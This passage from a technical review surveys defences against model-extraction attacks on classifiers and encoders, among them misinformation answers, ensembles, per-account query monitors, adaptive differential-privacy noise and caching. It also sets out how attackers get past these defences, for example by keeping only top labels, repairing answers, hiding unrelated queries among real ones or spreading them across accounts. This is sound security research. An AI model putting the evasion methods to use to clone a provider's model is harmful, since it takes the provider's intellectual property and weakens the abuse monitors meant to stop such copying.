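maximise ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

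subject to a limit ε on the distance between ỹ and y. The matrix G describes how each category's log-probability responds to changes in the clone's parameters. The provider has no access to the clone, so it computes G on a stand-in network. A fixed network with random, untrained parameters worked best. The program then tries each answer that gives a single category 100%, keeps the one that turns the gradient furthest, and mixes in as much of it as ε allows.

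Orekondy and colleagues tested six image classifiers against four attacks. The defence reduced clone accuracy by 30 to 53% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and by 13 to 28% on photographs of 200 bird species, while the provider's accuracy fell by 1 to 2%. A later method, gradient redirection (*How to Steer Your Adversary*, 2022), disturbs the attacker's gradients more strongly.

Kariyappa and Qureshi object that a mixture still contains much of the true answer. Suppose the model's true output is beagle 0.70, pug 0.20 and husky 0.10, and the provider mixes 60% of it with 40% of a false output that gives husky 1.00. The client receives beagle 0.42, pug 0.12 and husky 0.46. An honest customer who reads only the top label gets the wrong breed, but an attacker who trains on all the probabilities still learns that the picture looks much more like a beagle than a pug.

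Their experiments fit this explanation. When they increased the perturbation until the provider's own accuracy fell to 0%, clones of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50% accuracy. Under Adaptive Misinformation, by contrast, a picture whose confidence score is well below the threshold gets an answer that contains almost nothing of the model's true list of probabilities.

"Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation" claims that the defence's false answers are uncorrelated with the true ones. It supports this by measuring the Hellinger distance between them, which is 0 for identical lists of probabilities and 1 for lists with no overlap. On the digit classifier, with both defences tuned to 92% provider accuracy, the answers from Adaptive Misinformation were further from the true ones than those from Prediction Poisoning.

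However, distance is only indirect evidence. A provider that always swapped "beagle" and "husky" would send answers far from the truth, but an attacker who discovered the swap could undo it. A misinformation model with only two categories has a similar flaw on familiar pictures, where its answers are reliably wrong and the attacker can simply choose the other category. With 17 categories, ruling out one answer helps the attacker much less. The accuracy of the resulting clones is better evidence.

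### The experiments of 2019

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested four classifiers. In the KnockoffNets attacks, the attacker sent 50,000 pictures from a different collection:

| Classifier | Accuracy before the defence | Unrelated pictures used in training | Pictures the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.47% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters and digits |
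| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93.6% | ImageNet, a large general collection | CIFAR-100, similar photographs in 100 other categories |
| Flowers (Flowers-17) | 98.2% | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |

For JBDA, the attacker began with 150 real pictures and ran six rounds of alterations. In both attacks the clone had the same architecture as the classifier it copied, which favours the attacker.

Adaptive Misinformation showed its largest reported advantage over Prediction Poisoning on Flowers-17. The provider's accuracy was about 91% under both defenses, but the KnockoffNets clone reached 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Random guessing among 17 flowers would give about 6%, so the clone trained under Adaptive Misinformation was nearly useless.

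However, that setting also reduced the flower classifier's accuracy from 98.2%, so honest users lost about seven correct answers in every hundred. Kariyappa and Qureshi also claim that the defence can lower clone accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the provider's own accuracy by less than 0.5%. This result is separate from the 14.3% on flowers, and a provider should not expect to get both together.

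The advantage was small against JBDA, which produced weaker clones to begin with. The attacker could improve some of these clones by keeping only the top category of each answer, and Adaptive Misinformation then did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. With KnockoffNets, keeping only the top category made the clones worse.

### Several models that disagree

In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) replace the detector and the misinformation model with a group of classifiers. They train all of the classifiers to be right about ordinary pictures and to contradict one another about unrelated ones. The provider uses only one classifier for each query. If the service identifies dog breeds, an honest customer who sends a picture of a dog gets the right answer from any of the classifiers. An attacker who sends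 pictures of cats gets inconsistent answers, which give a clone no consistent boundary between breeds to learn.

To train the group, the developer minimises the average classification error on ordinary pictures plus a diversity term for unrelated ones:

log Σ_(a<b) exp(cos(ỹ_a, ỹ_b))

The sum runs over every pair of classifiers. The cosine is close to 1 when two classifiers give similar lists of probabilities and 0 when no category has a nonzero probability in both lists, so training makes their answers less alike.

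A secret function H turns each picture into a number, and the provider uses classifier number

1 + (H(x) mod N)

where N is the size of the group. Georgia Tech (2021) says the experiments used five. If H gives a picture the number 12, dividing by 5 leaves 2, so the third classifier answers.

H is itself an image classifier, trained on a task that the provider keeps secret. Slightly rotating or rescaling a picture usually does not change H's output, so an attacker cannot easily send altered copies of one picture to get an answer from every classifier and average the answers.

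Against KnockoffNets, the ensemble cut clone accuracy from 90.18% to 51.34% on digits and from 85.39% to 68.50% on CIFAR-10. The largest drop in the provider's own accuracy on any of five tasks was just under half a percentage point. The ensemble was much less effective against JBDA. On clothing, it only cut clone accuracy from 73.28% to 72.34%, and a variant of the attack did slightly better against the ensemble than against a single classifier. This is probably because JBDA's queries stay close to real pictures, on which Kariyappa and colleagues train all the classifiers to agree.

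### Using an account's recent queries

Neither Adaptive Misinformation nor the ensemble keeps a history of a client's queries, so each query gets the same answer whether the client has sent nothing else or 10,000 pictures of cats. The provider can therefore mislead an attacker from his first query, and the attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. But a cat picture that scores above the threshold always gets a true answer, however suspicious the client's other queries are. An honest customer who sends 900 clear photographs and one blurred one may also get a false answer for the blurred one. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested blacklisting users who send many unfamiliar pictures, but did not build this.

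Judging pictures one at a time is also inaccurate. *D-ADD* compares the highest-probability test with a detector that examines each account's recent queries. Both detectors were set to accept 95% of honest queries, and the table gives the share of attack queries they wrongly accepted.

| Classifier | Pictures the attacker sent | Highest probability of one query | Recent queries of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
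| Digits | Clothing | 5.26% | 0.00% |
| Clothing | Digits | 90.56% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.46% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.14% | 4.78% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.18% | 0.00% |

The comparison seems to use the plain test without outlier exposure, which is somewhat unfair to Adaptive Misinformation. Even so, an image that is ambiguous on its own is much easier to judge alongside the client's earlier images.

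For each account, the provider stores the internal features that the classifier computed for the latest 16 or 32 pictures. It sorts them by predicted category and compares their average and spread with those of the training pictures. The account's score is

Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

where N is the number of pictures in the window, n_c the number in category c, and d_c the distance between the client's pictures in that category and the training pictures. Above a threshold, the provider answers with a random category or a random list of probabilities.

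Under this design, one odd photograph hardly changes an honest client's score. But once the score is too high, even a clear picture of a dog gets a random answer. To get true answers again, the client has to send enough ordinary pictures to push the suspicious ones out of the window. The provider protects new clients by filling each new window with pictures from its own training data. As a result, an attacker may also get a few true answers from every new account.

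*D-ADD* gives the following accuracies for KnockoffNets clones:

| Classifier | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble | Account window with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.23% | 83.5% | 51.34% | 10.18% |
| Clothing | 48.67% | 27.5% | 15.28% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.11% | 77.2% | 68.50% | 12.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31% | 51.0% | 41.16% | 3.15% |
| Flowers | 82.35% | 27.2% | 30.15% | 6.88% |

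The account window leaves every clone little better than guessing. The middle columns are less reliable. The ensemble's figures for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 are identical to those Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021, although their undefended clones had different accuracies. The figures were probably copied from that paper, so small differences across a row mean little. Copying may also explain why the CIFAR-100 clone appears to do better against Adaptive Misinformation than against no defence.

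The provider's accuracy stayed the same on three of the five tasks. It fell by 0.28 percentage points on digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100. Both drops are larger than the "less than 0.1%" stated in the paper's text.

### Adding up what a client has learned

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gathers evidence for much longer. It estimates how much of each category a client has already explored, and sends its most harmful answers once the total passes a limit.

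The provider first places its training pictures on a two-dimensional map, with one cluster for each category. In a preliminary test on digits, Chen and colleagues found that pictures near the centre of a cluster were more useful for training a classifier than those near the edge. They therefore draw a sensitive region around each centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the training pictures, d̄. A client's picture at distance D from the centre has sensitivity

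s = ½ · erfc((D − d̄) / d̄)

The function erfc falls smoothly as its argument grows, so s is 0.92 at the centre and 0.50 at the edge of the region. The client's total for the category is

(r² / d̄²) · Σ s²

where r is the radius of a small circle that each picture covers on the map. If r were one-hundredth of d̄, a client would need about 2,400 different pictures at the centre, or 8,000 near the edge, to reach the limit of 0.2 used in the main experiments. Near-duplicates do not count, because their circles would overlap.

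The provider treats each new query in one of these ways:

| Position of the picture | Client's total for the category | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the sensitive region | Any | Altered probabilities, same top category |
| Inside, close to an earlier query | Any | True |
| Inside, in a new place | Below the limit | True, and added to the total |
| Inside, in a new place | Above the limit | Reversed |

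In the paper's list, images that overlap earlier ones get reversed answers, but its description of the algorithm reserves them for images in a new region, which makes more sense for a measure of how much the client has explored.

QUEEN therefore relies on history only in part. Pictures outside the region get altered probabilities from the first query, without any alarm.

The reversed answers are meant to make the clone unlearn. The provider trains several small models on parts of its data and averages their answers to estimate what the attacker's clone would currently say. If that estimate is ŷ′ and the true answer is ŷ, the provider sends

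ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ

Suppose the clone would give beagle 0.5, pug 0.3 and husky 0.2, while the true list is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Training on the true list would raise the clone's beagle probability from 0.5 towards 0.7, but training on this one lowers it towards 0.3. When the formula produces a negative probability, the provider sends the closest valid list instead.

QUEEN responds most strongly to the pictures that most resemble the training data, where Adaptive Misinformation would answer truthfully. This gives it some protection against attackers with realistic pictures. But an honest customer who uses the service heavily for years would also cover much of the map. QUEEN lowered the provider's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.74% to 90.01%.

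Adaptive Misinformation requires a manageable amount of computation. Processing 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries took 1.28 seconds without a defence, 2.37 with Adaptive Misinformation, 4.28 with QUEEN and 30.76 with Prediction Poisoning.

### Attackers with realistic pictures

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume that the attacker has few pictures of the kind the classifier was built for. *D-ADD* makes a similar assumption and defends it by arguing that an attacker with enough suitable pictures could train his own model without extraction. That argument overlooks the cost of labels. The attacker still needs the breeds in his photographs identified, and the classifier does that for a small fee.

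Tests in *D-ADD* measure how much a limited supply of real pictures is worth. The attacker either uses only his real pictures or mixes them with a much larger number of unrelated ones:

| Classifier | Real pictures | Clone from real pictures only | Clone from the mixture, no defence | Clone from the mixture, with D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 600 | 91.94% | 98.72% | 10.81% |
| Clothing | 600 | 73.88% | 81.00% | 13.66% |
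| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 36.28% | 87.38% | 11.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.48% | 89.44% | 27.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 33.16% | 61.72% | 14.03% |
| Flowers | 500 | 51.76% | 85.88% | 12.35% |

*D-ADD* counts these results as a success, because under the defence the unrelated pictures make the attacker's clone worse. That is fair, but an attacker who realises this can leave them out. He still gets a clone with nearly 92% accuracy from 600 real digits, and his queries look like an honest customer's, as MixMatch's did in the puzzle experiments.

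An attacker can also hide unrelated pictures among real ones. Suppose the detector treats a window as honest when at least 10% of its pictures are real. An attacker with 500 real pictures can then send nine unrelated ones after each and collect 5,000 true answers. With a window of five, at least one picture in five would have to be real, which would cut the total to 2,500 but also give the detector less evidence about other clients.

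### Attackers who repair the answers

An attacker who suspects that the answers he has collected are false can try to correct them before training. Chen and colleagues tested several correction methods against a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 50,000 queries from a general collection of photographs. The simplest method discards the probabilities and keeps only the top category. D-DAE identifies which defence the provider is using and trains a network to restore the original answers, and D-DAE+ is an improved version. Partial Bayes estimates the most likely original probabilities from the altered ones.

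| Attacker's treatment of the answers | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42% | 84.58% | 83.17% | 10.00% |
| Top category only | 83.78% | 83.78% | 82.11% | 81.17% |
| D-DAE | 87.42% | 84.36% | 78.38% | 78.21% |
| D-DAE+ | 87.42% | 86.44% | 84.51% | 50.24% |
| Partial Bayes | 87.42% | 87.24% | 86.93% | 84.24% |

QUEEN reduces a naive attacker's clone to guessing, but an attacker who ignores the probabilities and uses only the top category can raise the clone's accuracy to 81.17%. Most of QUEEN's answers must therefore still rank the correct category first. Against the best of these attacks, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the clone's accuracy by only half a percentage point, and it lowered the provider's own accuracy by more than two and a half points.

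Both defences worked better when the classifier had more categories. On the 200 bird species, the best clone reached 80.79% accuracy without a defence, 78.81% against Adaptive Misinformation and 70.19% against QUEEN.

Adaptive Misinformation may also have done badly on CIFAR-10 in Chen and colleagues' experiment because of the unrelated pictures used in its training. These were photographs of house numbers, while the attacker sent general photographs. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, Kariyappa and Qureshi used general photographs as the unrelated pictures, which were much closer to what their attacker sent. If this explains the difference, the defence works best when the developer has guessed what attackers will send. Neither team varied the unrelated pictures to test this.

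Prediction Poisoning is similarly weak against attackers who use only the top category, and *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) argues that it fails against them. Orekondy and colleagues had found that such attackers lose little on simple tasks. Without the probabilities, clone accuracy fell by 0.2% on CIFAR-10, though by as much as 23.4% on the bird species.

Random answers are harder to repair because they contain no information about the original answers. In *D-ADD*, an attack designed to use only the top categories produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 89.01% accuracy against an undefended classifier and 10.24% against the defence. An attacker is more likely to succeed by avoiding detection, using either realistic images or more accounts.

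*D-ADD* acknowledges that attackers can use multiple accounts but estimates that KnockoffNets needs 6 million queries, which would require thousands of accounts. Its own experiments copied classifiers with 60,000 queries or fewer. An attacker who got three true answers from each new account before triggering the alarm could collect 50,000 with about 17,000 accounts, fewer than the proxy service that Anthropic described was running.

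## Privacy noise that grows with the monitor's estimate

Yan and colleagues proposed that a provider add random noise to its true answers, and add more as its monitor estimates that a client has learned more about the model. A new client gets fairly accurate answers, which become close to random once the client has learned a great deal. Unlike the uncorrelated wrong answers of adaptive misinformation, noisy answers are still right on average, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the true ones.

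Yan and colleagues set the noise using differential privacy, a mathematical framework developed for publishing results from a dataset without exposing the people in it.

### What differential privacy protects

Suppose a hospital publishes a statistic about its patients. It satisfies differential privacy if it adds enough noise that any published figure is almost as likely with a given patient's record as without it. In the form that *MammothDP* (2026) gives, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

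Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that computes the result and adds the noise, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can affect the result. When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, a result can be at most about 11% more likely under one dataset than under the other. When ε is 2, it can be more than seven times as likely. A smaller ε requires more noise.

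This definition protects individual training records, but a provider worried about extraction wants to protect the whole model. An attacker can clone a diagnostic model without learning anything about a particular patient. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes inputs that a classifier labels so confidently that removing any one training record would not change the label. The provider can return those labels without noise and still give each record perfect privacy, but an attacker can use the same correct labels to train a clone.

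*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to differential privacy in machine learning, recommends choosing the guarantee to suit the threat. For extraction, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, defined one that protects the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model puts in one class and inputs it puts in another. Take two queries near the boundary, with true answers y₁ and y₂. The client sees only the noisy answers A(y₁) and A(y₂), and the noise has to satisfy

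e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

When epsilon is close to zero, the client can hardly tell whether the two queries have the same true answer, and so whether the boundary runs between them.

### Averaging away fixed noise

Laplace noise is a common choice for numerical answers. It is as likely to be positive as negative and is usually small. Its scale is the sensitivity (the most that the protected secret can change the answer) divided by epsilon. With a sensitivity of 1 and an epsilon of 2, the scale is 0.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 0.71. A single reply with that much noise is nearly useless if the answer is a probability between 0 and 1.

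However, an attacker can send the same query many times and average the replies. If the noise is drawn afresh each time, the errors tend to cancel. After r replies, with sensitivity Δf, the standard deviation of the average is

√2 · Δf / (ε · √r)

Averaging 100 replies reduces the noise from 0.71 to 0.07. If the provider halves epsilon from 2 to 1, the noise doubles for every customer, and the attacker needs 400 replies, four times as many, for the same precision.

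Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the budgets. A hundred fresh replies at an epsilon of 2 add up to an epsilon of 200, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. A fixed epsilon for each reply, with no limit on the number of replies, therefore gives no lasting protection.

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack on classifiers protected by Zheng and colleagues' method. For a mushroom classifier, the clone agreed with the original on 61% of inputs after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000. Li and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the constant privacy budget, and propose sorting queries into random groups and giving each group an unpredictable budget. Changing the size of the noise is not enough by itself, because independent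 errors that average zero still cancel out. The provider also has to make the errors correlated or let the budget run out.

### Blurring the decision boundary

Zheng and colleagues' boundary differentially private layer adds noise only to answers for queries near the decision boundary, because many extraction attacks concentrate their queries there. To check whether a query is near the boundary, the provider shifts each feature up and down by a small distance, Δ, and sees whether the model's prediction changes. This may take two extra predictions per feature, or 226 for a mushroom described by 113 features.

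If no shift changes the answer, the client gets the true one. Otherwise the provider flips the answer with probability

½ − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

This is 16% at an epsilon of 1 and 46% at an epsilon of 0.01. The mushroom classifier labels mushrooms as poisonous or edible, so at the stricter setting its answer about a borderline mushroom is little better than a coin toss. The budget is the same for every client and never changes.

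Zheng and colleagues tested the layer with logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a small neural network, using mushroom data and census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. With Δ at 1/8 and epsilon at 0.01, the layer reduced the agreement between clone and original by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, it had left more than 80% of answers unflipped in every case except logistic regression on the census data. The layer also protected the boundary better than flipping answers at random everywhere. When both methods had the same overall effect on the clone, the clone's agreement with the original on queries near the boundary was 5 to 7% lower with the layer.

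The layer protected larger models less. In a later journal version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng and colleagues extend it to more than two classes and test it on image classifiers. It reduced agreement by only 1.5% against an attacker who sent randomly chosen photographs. Against one who searched for the decision boundary, it reduced agreement by 4% on handwritten digits and 2.7% on CIFAR-10.

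They also found that the width of the protected zone mattered more than epsilon. Widening Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced extraction by up to 12%, while lowering epsilon from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4%, even though this made flips near the boundary about twice as frequent. This is discouraging for a defence that adjusts only epsilon. Epsilon had a larger effect in a variant without a fixed zone, where the chance of a flip increases gradually towards the boundary. The same change in epsilon then reduced extraction by up to 25%, but it also changed the share of unflipped answers by 35%.

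### From the monitor's estimate to epsilon

Yan and colleagues make the budget depend on what a client has already learned. Their monitor, which they simply call Monitor, compares the client's queries with the model's training data. It joins each query and its answer into a row, u, and calculates how strongly the row correlates with each training record. The information gained from that row is

I_u = PCC(D, u) · I_D − PCC(Q, u) · I_Q

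PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. D is the training data, and Q contains the client's earlier queries and answers. I_D and I_Q use entropy to measure how much information D and Q hold. The subtraction avoids counting the same information against the client twice.

Monitor then adds up the gains in each class and divides by the information the training data holds about that class. The result is the extraction status:

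Σ_k p_k · (Σ_(u in class k) I_u / I_k)

Here p_k is the share of the training data in class k, and I_k is the information in that class. If clients collude, the provider can put all their queries into the same Q, but it first has to find out which accounts belong together. Yan and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

One experiment compared Monitor with an older monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues, using an attack with repeated queries on a spam filter. After about 800 queries, the clone agreed with the filter on 69.90% of test emails. Monitor estimated 60.74%, and the older monitor estimated 29.47%. With an alarm threshold of 60%, Monitor would have raised the alarm at that point. The older monitor would have raised it only after about 1,700 queries, when the clone's agreement had reached 89.94%.

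The monitor's estimate can also rise for an honest client. Someone who uses a spam filter as intended sends emails much like those in its training data, so the queries correlate with that data. The monitor measures how much a client could have learned, which is weak evidence of whether the client is building a clone.

To turn the estimate into a budget, the provider sets a limit on the information it is willing to leak, L_t, and a total budget, ε. If a client has already gained L_i, the budget for the next answer is

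ε_i = √(p · (L_t − L_i)), with p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

Yan and colleagues chose p so that the area under this curve equals the total budget. They illustrate it with a limit of 10 and a total of 20/3, which reduces the formula to √(1 − L_i/10). If the provider uses the boundary layer to add the noise, the curve gives these chances of a flipped answer near the boundary:

| Information leaked so far | Epsilon for the next answer | Chance of a flipped answer |
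|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 7.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 30% |
| 9.9 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |

The noise therefore increases slowly until the client is close to the limit, and then quickly.

After each answer, the provider also subtracts the epsilon it just used from the total budget and recalculates p from what remains, a step the table leaves out. The budget therefore shrinks even when Monitor detects no new leak. In the example, a client who learned nothing from ten answers would have an epsilon of about 0.20 for the eleventh, with a 34% chance of a flip near the boundary. This limits averaging because each repetition is noisier than the last, but it also makes an honest customer's answers worse the more he uses the service.

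### Tests on small models

Yan and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regression and small neural networks, using datasets of 401 to 8,124 records about advertising, Titanic passengers, spam and mushrooms. The attacker repeated queries and averaged the answers.

Against the boundary layer with a fixed epsilon of 1, the clones' accuracy and their agreement with the original stayed above 80%, close to the results without a defence. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places was a slightly weaker defence than the layer. With the monitored budget, the clones' accuracy stayed between 50 and 60%, not much better than random guessing on a balanced two-class task. The clones improved quickly at first, while there was little noise, and stopped improving once the noise increased.

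In Yan and colleagues' tests, the defended model's accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the total budget and the leakage limit. They do not give separate figures for honest clients and attackers, so it is unclear how accurate the service would be for an honest client who had sent thousands of ordinary queries.

The comparison with the boundary layer is probably unfair. Zheng and colleagues designed the layer to store each noisy answer and return it again when the query is repeated, so averaging achieves nothing. Yan and colleagues do not mention this cache, and their attack could hardly have worked as described with the cache on. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the weakness more carefully, stating that without caching the layer cannot protect against a later extraction attack.

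The missing cache may also explain why lowering epsilon helped so much more in Yan and colleagues' tests than in Zheng and colleagues' own. With a cache, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query, whatever the epsilon. Without one, the attacker can repeat the query and take the majority reply, and epsilon determines how many repeats are needed. At an epsilon of 1, the majority of five replies is right about 97% of the time. At 0.01, it takes around 800 replies to reach similar accuracy.

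Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence slows extraction without ruling it out, and that it works less well on models with many features. They leave deep networks to future work. The monitor would probably need a different measure of similarity for such networks, because two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels.

### Noise that follows coverage

In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers called a representation, and similar pictures get similar representations. Customers use these representations to train their own small classifiers. A customer sorting pictures of clothing needs representations from one small region of the space of possible representations, while an attacker cloning the encoder needs them from across the whole space.

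B4B tracks how much of the space each account has covered. It divides the space into 4,096 buckets using locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar representations in the same bucket, and counts the buckets the account has filled. It then adds Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-curve kind, with standard deviation

σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1)

E is the fraction of buckets filled. The provider chooses β, the coverage it considers too high, and α, the approximate noise at that coverage. The constant λ keeps the noise small at lower coverage. In the main experiments, α was 1, β was 0.8 and λ was 10⁻⁶.

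With these settings, σ is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 0.5 at 76%. Dubiński and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the representations did no better than random guessing when σ was roughly 0.5. Honest users in their experiments filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, so they received almost no noise. An attacker sending ImageNet pictures filled 80% of them after about 100,000 queries.

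B4B also transforms each account's representations differently, for example by applying a random affine transformation (a linear one plus a constant shift) or by shuffling the numbers. A customer with one account can train on transformed representations almost as well as on the originals. An attacker with several accounts must convert all their representations to a common form before combining them. He uses part of his queries to send the same pictures from each account and learn how the results correspond.

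The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the original encoder's representations or on a clone's. The attackers queried with ImageNet pictures.

| User and defence | Queries | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, no defence | Whole dataset | 90.41% | 75.47% |
| Honest user, B4B | Whole dataset | 90.24% | 74.96% |
| Attacker, no defence | 50,000 | 65.2% | 63.1% |
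| Attacker, B4B | 50,000 | 35.72% | 19.74% |
| Attacker, no defence | 100,000 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Attacker, B4B | 100,000 | 12.01% | 19.96% |
| Attacker with two accounts, B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.56% | 23.41% |
| Attacker with six accounts, B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.62% | 24.32% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's clone became much worse when he sent more queries from one account, because the later representations were mostly noise. But he might discard those and train on the earlier ones. Dubiński and colleagues do not report how well a clone performs when trained on fewer than 50,000 queries from a single account.

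The defence was weaker in some other tests. When the attacker used 100,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web, the clone reached 40.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.01% for the same number of ImageNet pictures. On the easier clothing task, the ImageNet clone still reached 69.63%, down from 89.0% without the defence.

When Dubiński and colleagues added fixed noise with a σ of 0.1 to every answer, honest users kept 90.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the clone also kept 64.92%. Raising σ to 10 cut the clone's accuracy to 36.32%, but honest users' accuracy fell to 65.11%. B4B reduced the clone's accuracy to about the same level while honest users lost less than 0.2 percentage points.

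This defence depends on honest users having narrow needs. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered β to 0.3 to penalise attackers sooner, honest accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 88.1%. A customer who indexes photographs of every kind would cover much of the space and might get as much noise as an attacker.

More accounts did not help the attacker much in these tests. Dubiński and colleagues say that an attacker with ten accounts would have no data left to train the clone after matching the representations, because in their setup the attacker divides about 100,000 queries among the accounts and uses 10,000 from each for matching. They did not test ten accounts with 50,000 queries each. A provider can also choose transformations that are harder to undo. Converting the representations to binary values was the most effective, but it reduced honest users' accuracy in classifying house numbers from 75.47%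 to 68.42%.

### Whether the guarantee survives

Yan and colleagues do not prove that their full sequence of answers satisfies differential privacy. A budget that depends on a client's past queries does not necessarily break the guarantee. Suppose the provider calculates each budget only from the client's queries and the noisy answers it has already sent. For any given history, it would then have chosen the same budgets whichever secret model produced the answers. Each answer can change the odds between two possible secrets by a factor of at most e^(ε_i), so n answers can change them by at most

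e^(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n)

If the provider keeps the total of these budgets at or below ε, the whole history satisfies ε-differential privacy, even if the client chose each query after seeing the previous answer.

Yan and colleagues' method can meet the limit on the sum, because each answer normally uses only a fraction of the remaining budget. (With a leakage limit below 1.5 in their units, the first answer could use more than the total.) But the budget depends on the secret training data as well as the client's queries and noisy answers, because Monitor uses that data in its estimate. If the data contains an email very similar to the client's query, the estimate rises further and the next answer is noisier than it would otherwise be. A client who could measure the noise would therefore learn something about the data. This means the argument above does not hold, and the total epsilon controls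 the noise but is not a proven limit on what leaks.

A provider could avoid this by comparing queries with a public dataset that resembles the training data. The provider's estimates would probably be less accurate, but the amount of noise would no longer depend on anything secret.

The boundary guarantee has a different gap. Zheng and colleagues claim that it prevents an attacker from locating the boundary precisely, however many queries he sends, but their definition and proof cover only two answers at a time. If the attacker sends many different queries near the same stretch of boundary, each answer has its own chance of being flipped, and a clone trained on enough of them may learn where the majority answer changes. In the experiments, the clones did stop improving, usually before 5,000 queries and always by 20,000. That is evidence about the attack they tested, but it does not prove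 a limit for every attack.

Epsilon also means something different in the boundary definition than in local differential privacy, which *How to DP-fy ML* describes as requiring that an output be nearly as likely for any one input as for any other. Under the local definition, the epsilon of an answer that may have been flipped is the logarithm of the odds that it is true. A boundary epsilon of 1 then corresponds to 1.66 per answer, and 0.01 to about 0.14. A provider adding up privacy budgets over many answers would have to use these larger numbers.

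B4B has no epsilon and comes with no formal guarantee, so it depends entirely on its experimental results.

### Returning the same noisy answer

Caching answers solves the simplest form of the averaging problem. If the provider returns the same noisy answer to 100 identical queries, the error in the earlier example stays at 0.71 instead of falling to 0.07. Repeated answers reveal nothing new, so they need not use any privacy budget. In Yan and colleagues' method, this would spare an honest customer who asks the same question twice.

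B4B would benefit too. Sending the same picture again fills no new buckets, so the noise does not increase. If each reply contains fresh noise, averaging 25 replies reduces σ from 0.5 to 0.1, a level that barely affected the clone in the test with fixed noise. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

The disadvantage is that honest clients cannot discover a wrong answer by repeating their query. If the boundary layer has flipped "poisonous" to "edible" for a borderline mushroom, it will return "edible" every time.

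An attacker can also avoid an exact match by changing a query slightly. Li and colleagues say that simply blocking duplicates is impractical. The provider could round queries before looking them up, so that near-copies share an answer, but some customers would then get the answer to a slightly different query from the one they sent.

Caching is harder when the noise depends on the client. If each account has its own cache, an attacker with 100 accounts can still collect 100 independent answers to the same query. If all accounts share one, the provider has to decide whose noise to store. Storing the first answer would let a flagged client retrieve a newcomer's nearly exact answer, or give a newcomer the noise meant for a flagged client. The boundary layer avoids this problem because every client has the same budget. B4B could use a separate cache for each account because its transformations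 prevent an attacker from averaging answers across accounts until he has matched their representations.

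## Degraded and misleading text from language models

The provider of a language model has more options for misleading an attacker than the owner of a dog-breed classifier, who can name the wrong breed. A language model's answer may be a proof, a contract or a program, and many different texts would serve the customer equally well, so the provider can change much of the wording and still send a correct answer.

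Wrong answers, however, are sometimes easy to catch. An attacker can run a program to see whether it works, or compare a maths answer with a known solution, and throw away the records that fail. A mistake in a contract is harder to find, but an honest customer would struggle to find it too. Researchers have therefore mostly altered the reasoning trace while trying to keep the final answer correct.

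### What a student learns from a trace

Attackers commonly train a student on text by supervised fine-tuning. The training program takes each stored prompt and response and adjusts the student to give a higher probability to every token of the response. For a prompt q and a response made up of tokens r_1, r_2 and so on, it minimises

−Σ_t log P(r_t | q, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

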